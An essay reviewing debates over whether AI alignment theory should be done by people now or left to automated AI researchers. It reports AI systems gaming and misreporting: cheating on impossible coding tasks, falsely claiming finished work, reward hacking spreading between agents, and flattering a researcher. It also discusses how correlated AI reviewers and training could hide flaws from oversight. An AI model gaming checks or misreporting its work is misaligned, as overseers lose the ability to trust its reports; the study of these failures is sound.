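Wyeth suspects that the problem is partly alignment, since the models don't seem interested in helping with his research. If he is right, they may be more capable of conceptual work than they appear, and a better training method could bring this out fairly suddenly. But training a model to help with vague questions would be hard if the people rating its answers can't tell insight from jargon.

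There are few public examples of AI-assisted alignment theory from late 2026, and the two clearest don't show AI choosing the concepts. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) came out of a training program for alignment researchers. It models a person as a series of selves who may fail to cooperate, and introduces new kinds of equilibrium for games between them. The author developed the mathematics with substantial help from AI, but the post builds on their own earlier model of self-sabotage.

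In the other example, an alignment organization called Resolution translated work by the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka into Lean, as EconoTimes reported in *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026). Resolution expects this to support future alignment research. But this is formalization in the mathematicians' sense, and it is not evidence either way on whether AI can do what Africa calls formalization.

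### Choosing the right mathematical object

Alex Altair (2025), an agent foundations researcher, describes his field in *Agent foundations* as trying to understand something real by almost entirely mathematical means, while still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. He argues that this differs from ordinary mathematics, where researchers can study whatever axioms they like, and from ordinary science, where they look for a theory that fits their observations.

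Altair's model is Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which defined computation. Turing wanted to understand something real, but Altair doubts that he got stuck on anything an experiment would have resolved. Once people had a good definition, they could prove a great deal about computers without building any. Altair thinks researchers already have enough experience of agents to define agency in the same way. On this view, the hard part is finding the definition, and much of what AI did in 2026 corresponds to the proofs that came after Turing's.

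Conant and Ashby's Good Regulator Theorem (1970) illustrates how much depends on that earlier step. According to the theorem, anything that successfully controls a system must contain a model of it. This would be very useful to know about AI, but Nayebi (2026) points out in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* that the theorem's notion of a model can be trivial. On a simple task, a controller may succeed by always doing the same thing, without predicting anything.

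In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved a more informative result about agents that can see the whole state of their environment and don't act at random. If such an agent performs well enough on *every* goal in a sufficiently varied set of multi-step tasks, it must contain a good estimate of what each action will lead to. To get this result, someone had to notice that the old definition let in trivial cases and find a condition that excluded them, which an AI whose only aim was a valid proof would have had no reason to do.

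Even so, parts of this work are checkable. Finding a case that breaks a definition, such as a river that counts as having a goal, is a search problem, and AI is good at those. AI can also prove that two definitions are equivalent. People trusted Turing's definition of computation partly because very different attempts to define it picked out the same functions. If three groups independently defined agency and AI proved their definitions equivalent, this would be a sign that they had found something real, though all three could still have missed what matters for safety.

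Altair's critics think his field could also use experiments. One critic objected that people and current AI models are both agents to some degree, so a theory of agency should predict something about them. The critic also suggested that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat definition. Another commenter answered that many basic concepts in science came from thinking, including information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The critic replied that experiments later refined those theories and eliminated their rivals.

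If Altair is right that experiments can't help, AI will have little feedback to learn from, and people may keep choosing the definitions for longer. If his critics are right, theorists should be deriving predictions from their definitions and testing them on existing models, which is the kind of work AI can speed up. Africa said tools for doing this were the advance most likely to change his forecast, because they would move formalization toward the category above it. So a stronger case for treating agent foundations as an empirical subject weakens the case that it needs human labor.

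### How much faster theory could get

Even if AI never chooses a definition, it can speed up the rest of a theory project. Suppose a theorist spends 40% of the time choosing definitions and 60% on proofs, reading and calculation. If AI makes the second part 50 times as fast and doesn't help with the first, the project takes 0.4 + 0.6/50 = 0.412 of the original time, so it goes about 2.4 times as fast. If AI also doubles the speed of choosing definitions, as Africa expected, the project goes 4.7 times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

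| Share of time spent choosing definitions | No AI help with definitions | AI makes choosing definitions twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 2.5 |

We can treat the 60 units of conceptual work in the earlier example of ten researchers as theory projects of this mixed kind. Starting with theory then succeeds if AI speeds up the theory work at least about 1.7 times, while starting with experiments requires a speedup of about 3.2 times. At a speedup of 2.4 or 2.5, the researchers therefore have to start with theory. At 4.6 or more, they can succeed in either order, and at 1.2 they fail in either order.

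Of the six cases, the advice to move now is therefore most useful for a project that is mostly definitions, with some help from AI, and for a project with fewer definitions and no help. The time shares are invented, and a researcher who knows how a particular agenda divides up could estimate them much better. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that faster proofs improve the choice of definitions, because a theorist who can see in an afternoon what follows from a definition will abandon bad ones sooner.

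### How long the gap might last

People who expect AI to take over conceptual work soon can point to how quickly the human share of mathematics shrank. In the summer of 2025, Kearns and Roth were giving AI sketches of proofs, and by November 2026, Khanna and his coauthors were getting the main ideas from it. AI might take over choosing problems next. Africa himself allowed that research taste might come from good reasoning and a large enough search, in which case AI could acquire it quite suddenly. One person he consulted thought that by the end of 2026 people might not have better views than AI, though Africa called this highly speculative.

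Researchers who know the field well have also underestimated AI. Wyeth lost a bet about how long a task AI would be able to complete, and acknowledged that his published account of what language models could do had held up badly after less than a year. He had also doubted that they would have original insights. According to an older comment in his notes, they would be useful for proving conjectures but not for coming up with new mathematical concepts. The first half of that prediction now looks right, but the code in the Unique Games proof is evidence against the second.

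Chen and colleagues' work on alignment failures suggests the same thing, since their agents did no better when they started from human ideas. But the agents could use benchmarks to find out which of their own ideas worked. The mathematical results have the same limitation. In every case where AI has clearly done better than experts, people had already set the target, and the AI's progress towards it could be checked easily. The reports from agent foundations describe what happens without a set target or an easy check.

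Money may have widened the difference. Wyeth notes that AI companies came to value high scores in mathematics for marketing and recruitment, which brought far more resources into a field that had never had many. He suggests that these resources alone might produce many more theorems, even without AI that is superhuman at mathematics. Nobody gets a comparable reward for a better definition of agency. But companies do want AI that can choose good research questions in machine learning, and that ability might carry over to alignment theory, even if nobody trains AI for alignment theory directly.

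Africa's forecast for formalization, which runs until September 2027, is still plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. His forecast for mathematics failed, but that is only a mild reason to doubt this one, since he expected formalization to be slow for a different reason. A researcher who wants to do work that AI won't soon repeat should look for problems that nobody has managed to state properly, and should expect AI to do most of the proofs. For the same reason, grantmakers who follow Africa's advice should now be more careful with the half about open-ended technical work. Mathematicians who are mainly good at proving things have to compete with a model that solved ten old problems for about $2,000, while those who are good at deciding what to prove are probably a better investment than before.

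## Whether automated conceptual work could be trusted

Suppose next year an AI model proposes a new definition of what it means for a system to have a goal, along with forty pages of argument. The definition might be the best anyone has produced, but people would still have to find out whether it was, and they couldn't do that with a benchmark or a proof checker.

This gives researchers a second reason to do conceptual work themselves. Even if the next model can do such work, people might still be unable to tell whether the work is good, because a more capable model could also make more convincing mistakes. Wyeth already has a mild form of this problem with models that call his careless guesses brilliant.

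It is also hard to tell which human theorists are right, but as Carlsmith points out, people judge research partly by the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider its authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed it. We usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to find the right answer. We have much less evidence of this for an AI whose training may have rewarded it for seeming right, so we have to examine its work more closely.

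### Three kinds of evaluation

Carlsmith distinguishes three ways people evaluate research. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved, as Anthropic did with its automated researchers. In what he calls normal science, they ask harder questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or which explanation fits the data, but they can run more experiments to help settle them. He includes mathematics in this category because people are good at checking proofs, and he thinks much of alignment research belongs there too. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, without ever getting to see the answer.

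Carlsmith considers the third kind of evaluation the weakest because disagreements in philosophy and politics tend to persist, whereas biologists and physicists have resolved many of theirs. A commenter on his essay suggested that this is because a scientist with an unpopular theory, such as plate tectonics, can keep gathering evidence until the doubters give in. Without decisive evidence, the commenter said, bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise in the field and hire others like themselves. Carlsmith is a little more hopeful, because philosophers often agree on which papers are good even when they disagree about the conclusions. That agreement might help people train an AI to match the best human philosophers.

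These categories depend on how people can check a result, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made testable predictions, so Carlsmith counts it as normal science.

Another commenter thought this understated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter had found two figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long cells take to reabsorb the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Repeating the experiments would probably have confirmed both. The commenter suggested that one experiment had really measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between the cells. Carlsmith replied that people can test such an explanation once somebody proposes it.

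The commenter answered with a more serious difficulty, which is that a researcher can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but not its claim that nothing is missing. An AI could therefore pass every check on what it says and still leave out what matters most. Carlsmith pointed out that capability research has the same problem, since nobody can verify that an AI has suggested the best design for a new model. However, a company that overlooks a better design loses some efficiency, while one that overlooks a flaw in a safety argument might deploy a dangerous system.

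### Automating empirical research first

Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will require a good deal of conceptual research. But he thinks people should first automate empirical alignment research, which they can check, and then use huge amounts of it to get better at evaluating conceptual research.

Automated researchers could test methods of scalable oversight such as *debate*, in which one AI argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a person judges. They could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. In philosophy, they could plant subtle mistakes in arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether a debate helps those people find the mistakes. To test forecasting, they could train a model only on data from before a certain date and ask it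 to predict what happened next.

Other experiments would study how an AI's behavior carries over to harder problems. Suppose people can judge answers to physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, harder level. They can train a model on the easiest level and check whether it also does well on the second, which would be some evidence about how it would do on the third. Interpretability might add evidence about whether the model selects answers because they are correct or only because people will approve of them.

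If this works, it weakens the case for moving to conceptual work now. That case assumes that most parallelizable work can wait, but experiments on evaluation can't wait if people need them to automate everything else. Theory written by people in the meantime also loses much of its value if AI can soon produce theory that people have good reason to trust. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major untestable conceptual advances, just as they might build an AI physicist without first doing a lot of new physics. He doesn't recommend how to split effort, though, and he still sees a use for conceptual work in setting strategy and choosing between experiments.

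A commenter doubted that the experiments with easier problems would show whether a model can be trusted with research that people can't judge. A model that had learned to do research that only looks good to people would succeed at the levels they can judge, just as a model that had learned to do good research would, but it would fail at the level they can't. The tests with planted mistakes have a similar limit, since people can only plant the kinds of mistakes they already know about.

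Anthropic has tried this, with some discouraging results. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, who now works there, reported that his team had spent much of 2025 focusing its scalable oversight research on difficult tasks without clear standards and had made little progress. The team's best guess at the reason was that the tasks for which it had correct answers didn't benefit from reasoning. The methods might therefore still work on better test problems, but Carlsmith's plan depends on finding them.

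Leike remains optimistic because people can measure progress in many areas of alignment, and because decisions that depend on research taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time. The second reason isn't very convincing, since a team can choose the wrong benchmark in an afternoon and then spend months improving its score.

### Fuzzy tasks

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain in detail how people could come to trust bad automated research. They imagine a developer that uses each generation of AI agents, together with people, to study the next. The research ends in an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the agent, which then helps assess its successor. The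 paper assumes that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, so its argument doesn't depend on sabotage.

The paper calls a task *crisp* if people can verify success and experts agree on the right answer, and *fuzzy* if there are no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably recognize a bus in a photograph, even though it is hard to write exact rules for doing so. A fuzzy task is *hard to supervise* if human judgment about it is also systematically flawed, so asking more people may not help.

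Deciding what an experiment implies is often a task of this kind. A company can't safely test a powerful system by giving it a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system. Chen and colleagues, whose agents did well on ten measurable alignment failures, accept that their results may not extend to this kind of research.

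People have often judged such questions badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves traveled through an invisible substance called the ether, until later experiments exposed the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this process, because one overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by Charlie Griffin for colleagues at the same institute, gives this lack of safe feedback as a reason AI may take over alignment research more slowly than capability research.

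Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why people may find it harder to catch AI's errors:

- **Training hides mistakes.** If developers reward research that people approve of, they remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the others. Suppose a model's papers contain 100 errors and reviewers would catch 80. If training eliminates exactly those 80, the papers are much better, but review no longer catches anything.
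- **AI makes strange mistakes.** Reviewers may not look for errors that no person would make. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would tell the model what the test is for.
- **People may not understand the argument.** A solution for a system far more capable than people might use concepts that nobody can follow.
- **Agents make the same mistakes.** They often share training data, and copies of one model share everything it learned.

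The paper also warns that agents will produce far more research than people can review carefully.

The evidence is best for the first reason. According to the paper, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes similar behavior mostly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. Still, people caught these cases, and the paper's main concern is the ones they don't catch. The third reason is more speculative because it concerns systems well beyond those of 2026.

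### Ten reviews of one flaw

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. But suppose all ten assume that a model behaves like a character it learned to play during training. If this is false for the next agent, none of the papers supports that conclusion, and anyone who counted them as ten separate reasons will be much too confident.

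Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose ten AI reviewers read a safety argument that contains a serious flaw, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they all miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the reviewers are effectively identical, the chance is 20%, the same as with one reviewer.

Most real groups of reviewers fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of flaws lie in a blind spot that all ten share, and that the reviewers miss any other flaw independently, with probability *q*. For each to miss 20% of flaws overall, 0.05 + 0.95*q* must equal 0.2, so *q* is about 0.158. All ten then miss a flaw with probability

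0.05 + 0.95*q*¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Two reviewers would both miss 7.4% of flaws, and ten would miss 5%. A thousand more wouldn't reduce this any further.

| How the reviewers' mistakes are related | Chance that all ten miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 million |
| Flaws vary gradually from easy to hard, and the same ones are hard for everyone | 1 in 450 |
| Everyone shares a blind spot that covers 5% of flaws | 1 in 20 |
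| Identical | 1 in 5 |

In both middle rows, the correlation between any two reviewers' mistakes is 0.21 (the second row assumes that difficulty follows a beta distribution). The risk can therefore be 0.2% or 5% at the same average correlation, depending on how the reviewers' blind spots overlap.

An average correlation of 0.21 is realistic for some AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured that correlation among ten judges that chose the better of two replies. They made the ten judges by giving two different prompts to each of five small open models. The paper estimates that all ten provided only as much statistical information as about 3.5 independent judges.

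More capable models shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right more than 90% of the time on the main test. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges would be. They were still much more accurate than the small models, so the correlation doesn't justify replacing them with worse judges.

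Two earlier studies found a similar pattern. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found about as much overlap between models from different companies as between models from the same company, so a company may gain little by having a competitor's model review its work. All three studies used much simpler questions than whether an alignment theory is right, and errors on that question could overlap more or less.

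A human reviewer could help a lot if people have different blind spots from the AI reviewers. In the example with the shared blind spot, suppose one person misses only 20% of the flaws that all the AI reviewers miss. Adding that person would reduce the chance of missing a flaw from 5% to 1%, while adding another copy of the AI would barely reduce it. But 20% may be optimistic if developers trained the AI to write papers that people approve of.

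### Mistakes that spread

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. The agents were told not to cheat, and 7% did when they worked alone, but 94% did after seeing that the team's automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that saw these cheats in the team's record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

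A hundred agents on a research team may therefore agree only because they copied one of them. Vaid tested only programming, mostly with a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and warnings from honest agents prevented much of the cheating in other models. But conceptual research has no hidden test to show which agent was right, so a team might accept a bad assumption without any agent knowing to warn the others.

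### Would people believe the research?

A reader of the forum summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* expected people to be less gullible than the paper suggests, giving all AI research less weight once they know that some of it is bad. Millions of AI papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones, and the main harm would be lost productivity. This would be safer than false confidence, but it would strengthen the case for human research, whose results people would still be willing to act on.

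However, it is hard to know how much to discount the research. Another reader compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts allowed for many borrowers defaulting together, but they estimated the correlation from years when house prices had only risen. Alignment researchers could make a similar mistake if they estimate how often AI reviewers fail together by studying problems that people already understand.

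### Two remedies

Because human approval isn't a reliable guide on these tasks, Bowkis and colleagues consider two other ways to train agents for them. One is to use tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become better at designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the agent may learn only to predict the results of poor tests. People can't directly check whether the skill carried over unless they can already judge the new tests. Otherwise, they would need a very good understanding of how training generalizes, or a better way to judge the tests.

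The other remedy is scalable oversight, which can split a difficult judgment into easier ones. Some of these will still be fuzzy, such as how much weight to give an experiment on a weaker model. This is acceptable if people can judge the parts better than the whole, but someone then has to combine the judgments. In a debate, the AIs can reduce a claim to a series of deductive steps, so people can reject it if they find one bad step. A safety assessment instead combines many interdependent probabilities, and the paper argues that no existing method does this satisfactorily.

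Some of the work may be easier than the paper suggests. A reader who tests physical systems that use AI argued that engineers can often turn a vague question, such as whether a system behaves acceptably, into a measure of how many relevant situations they have tested. The reader agreed that this doesn't help them combine correlated evidence.

Many of the projects that Bowkis and colleagues recommend are experiments that fit easily into Carlsmith's plan. In one, a red team would hide errors in a set of papers and other people would try to find them with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues also want new oversight methods that can handle correlated evidence, which will probably also require theory. Someone convinced that people can't yet judge AI's conceptual work therefore has a good reason to study evaluation, but less reason to work on a definition of agency, unless they expect that definition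 to help people judge AI research.

### Understanding before delegating

Some critics think people can't safely delegate alignment until they understand most of it themselves, because otherwise they couldn't recognize a bad solution. The critics worry most about research that works on current models but would fail on very different, more capable ones. If nobody understands why a method should still work on those models, people may accept it just because it looks good. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay also found it unclear which alignment work people have to finish before they build an automated researcher and which they can leave to it.

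Carlsmith considers a version of this objection that compares superintelligence to a rocket, which engineers have to understand extremely well because the forces are so great. He agrees that someone has to understand a superintelligence deeply to build it safely, but by then AI may be doing the building, so people might not need that understanding themselves. He also thinks that experiments and mathematics can provide much of the understanding, as they did for rockets and nuclear reactors. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks deep understanding can only come from philosophy, but it still leaves people without a way to know whether the AI understands the problem.

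Leike gives a better answer to that worry. As in his original plan, the first automated researcher only has to be as good at alignment research as human researchers, who can understand its work because alignment is their own field. Before they first delegate, they would therefore need to understand only enough to judge research at their own level.

This works best for empirical research, where people are fairly good judges. In conceptual research, experts disagree about whose work is good, so it isn't clear which of them an AI should match. People also have to decide at every generation whether the evidence is strong enough to trust the next one, and Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be overconfident.

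The objection therefore doesn't show that people must finish the theory before they delegate any of it. But it is a good reason to have some people who have worked on the problem long enough to notice what an AI has left out, especially as they can't rely on the AI's assurance that nothing is missing. Their own theories might be worthless once AI can produce better ones, but the time spent developing them would still be useful if it made them better reviewers.

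## Whether slow theoretical work can pay off in time

Theorists usually want more than to become better reviewers. They want somebody to finish the theory and use it to make AI safe. But if companies automate AI research within a few years, people won't have time to finish an agenda that needs decades of work. A theorist with three years before automation would finish only 12% of a 25-year chain from Soares's toy model.

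Defenders of slow theory can argue that automation is further off than this, or that people don't have to finish the theory themselves. The second argument would hold even if automation is close.

### How much time is left

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. Earlier that year he had estimated three to five, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes testing for it by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Soares used general relativity as an example of work that requires years of rebuilding one's ideas, so an AI that passed this test could presumably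 do alignment theory too.

Digg reported that in November Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "minimal AGI" would exist before 2028. Minimal AGI is a lower bar, roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. Such a system might do a lot of routine research and still be unable to choose a good definition of agency.

Some forecasters expect AGI much later. Lee (2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts titled *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports a median date of 2050 from LEAP, a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. LEAP counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms top experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. AI could automate most alignment research well before it meets that definition.

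The recent record also counts against forecasts of slow AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took six to 18. If Hassabis's forecast is off by the same factor of one to three, the corrected forecast is two to nine years, although that factor comes from much shorter forecasts.

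The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median respondent in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

Forecasters have done better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The respondents made one large error, underestimating the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. But someone deciding whether to begin a long theoretical project needs forecasts for several years ahead, and those have been much less reliable.

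Few forecasts concern alignment research specifically. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* estimates that AI could replace alignment researchers in about 2031. It takes this date from a model of AI progress that predicts when AI could replace an AI company's programmers, which in that model requires managing projects that would take a person 130 years. The essay assumes that replacing alignment researchers requires the same ability, an assumption it calls naive. A theorist might therefore have two years or ten, and we can't tell which from these forecasts.

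### Leaving the theory for AI to finish

In April 2025, Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that slow theoretical work can be useful even if people have no hope of finishing it. Once AI systems can do alignment research, somebody will have to decide what they work on. People can only assign directions they can describe, and human research increases the number of those directions. Without it, people would have to rely more on AI's own judgment about what matters.

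Nesov thinks people can direct AI better when they already understand the subject. Suppose a theorist spends two years trying to define what a goal is and fails. The theorist may still end up with five conditions that any good definition has to meet and a dozen counterexamples to earlier definitions. An AI could do much more with those than with a bare request to define a goal. This fits Wyeth's experience that models are much more useful when he knows exactly what to ask for.

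The argument holds even if timelines are certain to be short. It applies best to agent foundations and decision theory, because interpretability and AI control might be useful even before AI takes over the research. It is weaker for theory that people need before they hand over the work. For example, a half-finished method for judging AI's conceptual research won't help a company decide whether to trust its agents.

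One reader compared theory to research on aging. Many people expect AI to solve aging, but scientists who follow patients for decades are still collecting data that AI will need. Theory differs because an AI might repeat twenty years of it in a month, while nobody can collect twenty years of medical records that fast. The head start from theory therefore lasts only if AI would otherwise take a worse direction or take too long to find a good one.

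The mathematical results of 2026 give some idea of what AI uses from earlier human work. AI proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and VP ≠ VNP as people had stated them, but it did not use Geometric Complexity Theory, the most ambitious method people had developed for problems like VP ≠ VNP. If alignment theory turns out the same way, people will help AI more by stating problems well than by building elaborate partial solutions.

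Another reader objected that Nesov seemed to assume the AI taking over the research would have few aims of its own. Someone replied that AI systems at the time were like that. This was a fair answer in early 2025, but some agents now cheat to get a better score. Such an agent might respond to a carefully written theory agenda with work that only looks like progress.

### Who would run the research?

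In the most popular reply to Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic argued that an agenda is useful to AI researchers only if somebody tells them to pursue it. He expected those instructions to come from the leaders of AI companies or from AI agents the leaders trusted. So he advised theorists to put a lot of effort into becoming credible and into explaining, in a way many people accept, how their work would help. Otherwise, he thought, the AI researchers would probably never pursue the agenda and the work would be wasted.

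Jurkovic also expected a period when AI is very good at carrying out research but not at managing it, and companies want to hire experts to supervise large numbers of agents. A theorist with no recognized credentials or contacts at a company might not get hired for this work. He noted a conflict in his advice, because he would postpone engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering much easier, but such projects are a good way to earn credibility.

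John Wentworth, one of the theorists whose research programs Soares had mentioned, thought this overstated the importance of company leaders. He argued that no company was far ahead of its rivals, and that if even one kept selling access to nearly the best models, outside researchers could use them on whatever they liked. He thought those researchers should get good at using AI to do research and worry less about convincing executives.

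Lucas Teixeira replied that companies would still have far more computing power than anyone else. He expected them to keep more of it for their own projects once AI could automate research, leaving outsiders unable to compete. He added that speeding up outsiders' theoretical work wouldn't help if a company built a catastrophic system before they finished. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research at all. He also thought that developing models and using them were different skills, so at least some developers would keep selling access to their models.

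Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought companies might start selling their best models only to large, vetted customers. If a model became very useful for cyberattacks and people could get around its safeguards, selling it to the public might bring lawsuits and political pressure. Ruthenis suggested that alignment researchers arrange early access with a company in advance.

### Access in 2026

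Ruthenis was right about the reason. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. The controls banned foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models, so the company suspended access for everyone. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the public regained access to Fable about two weeks later. Fable has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but more safeguards. Only selected users, including more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, got access to Mythos.

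A CNBC report from July, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), describes government officials deciding which organizations could use the newest models. OpenAI had also restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. In October, the government still hadn't published its framework, so outside researchers couldn't know which future models it would cover.

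Even so, Wentworth's prediction was fairly accurate for most of the year. Fable was back by July, and OpenAI released Astra more widely by September. VentureBeat mentions a 16-year-old who solved open problems in combinatorics with an AI system she ran from her laptop. An outside theorist needs similar resources, since theory requires hardly any computing power for experiments.

According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. These models include the version of Claude that proved the Riemann hypothesis. People in and around the companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If companies do this, an outside theorist might have to ask one of them to run the agenda, as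 Jurkovic expected.

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used METR's data to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capabilities index between late February and late September. Counting the weeks when Fable was offline raised the average only to 5.4. Ordinary release delays therefore kept outsiders behind much more than the government's ban did.

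Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Before a company releases a model, it has to build safeguards and interfaces and deal with legal questions, none of which helps it build the next model. Faster progress also widens the gap even if the delay stays the same. If models improve twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a 90-day delay leaves the public as far behind as a 180-day delay used to.

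Patel proposes that a company shouldn't be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. He would accept public versions that refuse to do advanced machine-learning research. The rule would give theorists better access, and the refusals would hardly affect someone working on definitions of agency. But the refusals could be a serious problem for outside researchers who do empirical alignment work, because their daily tasks are mostly machine learning.

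Using the models is also expensive. In August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, according to company figures in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026). Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000. Theorists may not need that much. If they do, a well-funded institute could pay for a few of them, but most independent researchers couldn't afford it.

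For now, outsiders can probably use public models to make good progress on a theory. It is less clear that they can do so during the months that matter most, when the best systems may be available only inside AI companies and improving quickly. They would also have to persuade companies to use what they found.

### Agendas that companies recognize

*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* takes a position close to Jurkovic's. It predicts that when the first automated alignment researchers arrive, AI companies will direct most of the AI labor that speeds up research. An agenda will then benefit a lot from being *legible*, meaning that company staff can easily see why it is promising. The essay notes that legibility already influences which problems human researchers choose.

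The essay's extreme example is infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn when the real world is too complicated to match any hypothesis it can represent. According to the essay, there is little chance that companies would spend their whole budget for automated alignment research on this theory, even if it were the best route to alignment. People who believe in it might do better to look for a similar direction that companies would accept.

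But an agenda made of long chains of dependent steps couldn't use the whole budget. If safety research got 12% of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents, about the same as its share of the computing power for AI-run research, it would have 3,600 agents, and 1% of those would be 36. That could be plenty for theory that only a few workers can usefully do at once. A theorist may therefore need to convince only one research team at a company.

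Making an agenda easier to understand can also change it. Companies readily understand benchmarks and experiments, so a theorist who wants their support may drift toward work that AI can already do. Formalizing a question avoids some of this drift, because it makes the question easier to explain while keeping it theoretical. The theorist could also show that the question matters by using it to predict something about an existing model.

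### What a head start is worth

Charbel-Raphaël, another of Nesov's critics, agreed that giving a future AI half a paper on decision theory is probably better than giving it nothing. But he guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. People could spend the same hours on the safety of existing systems, or on policy. He also suspected that theorists liked Nesov's argument because it let them continue their existing work, which may be true but doesn't make the argument wrong.

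A rough calculation shows what his estimate depends on. Suppose that a human head start is valuable only if the agenda is sound, AI takes it up, and the human work makes the result better or earlier than AI would have managed alone. Let *s* be the chance that the agenda is sound, *u* the chance that AI takes it up, and *c* the chance that the human start changes the result if both of those are true. The chance that the head start pays off is then

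*s* × *u* × *c*.

The numbers below are invented. Multiplying the three middle values gives an overall chance of 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.4%. The last column shows how the overall chance changes when one value varies and the other two stay in the middle.

| | Low | Middle | High | Chance that the head start pays off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agenda is sound (*s*) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 0.2% to 0.8% |
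| AI takes it up (*u*) | 20% | 40% | 80% | 0.2% to 0.8% |
| The human start changes the result (*c*) | 1% | 5% | 25% | 0.08% to 2% |

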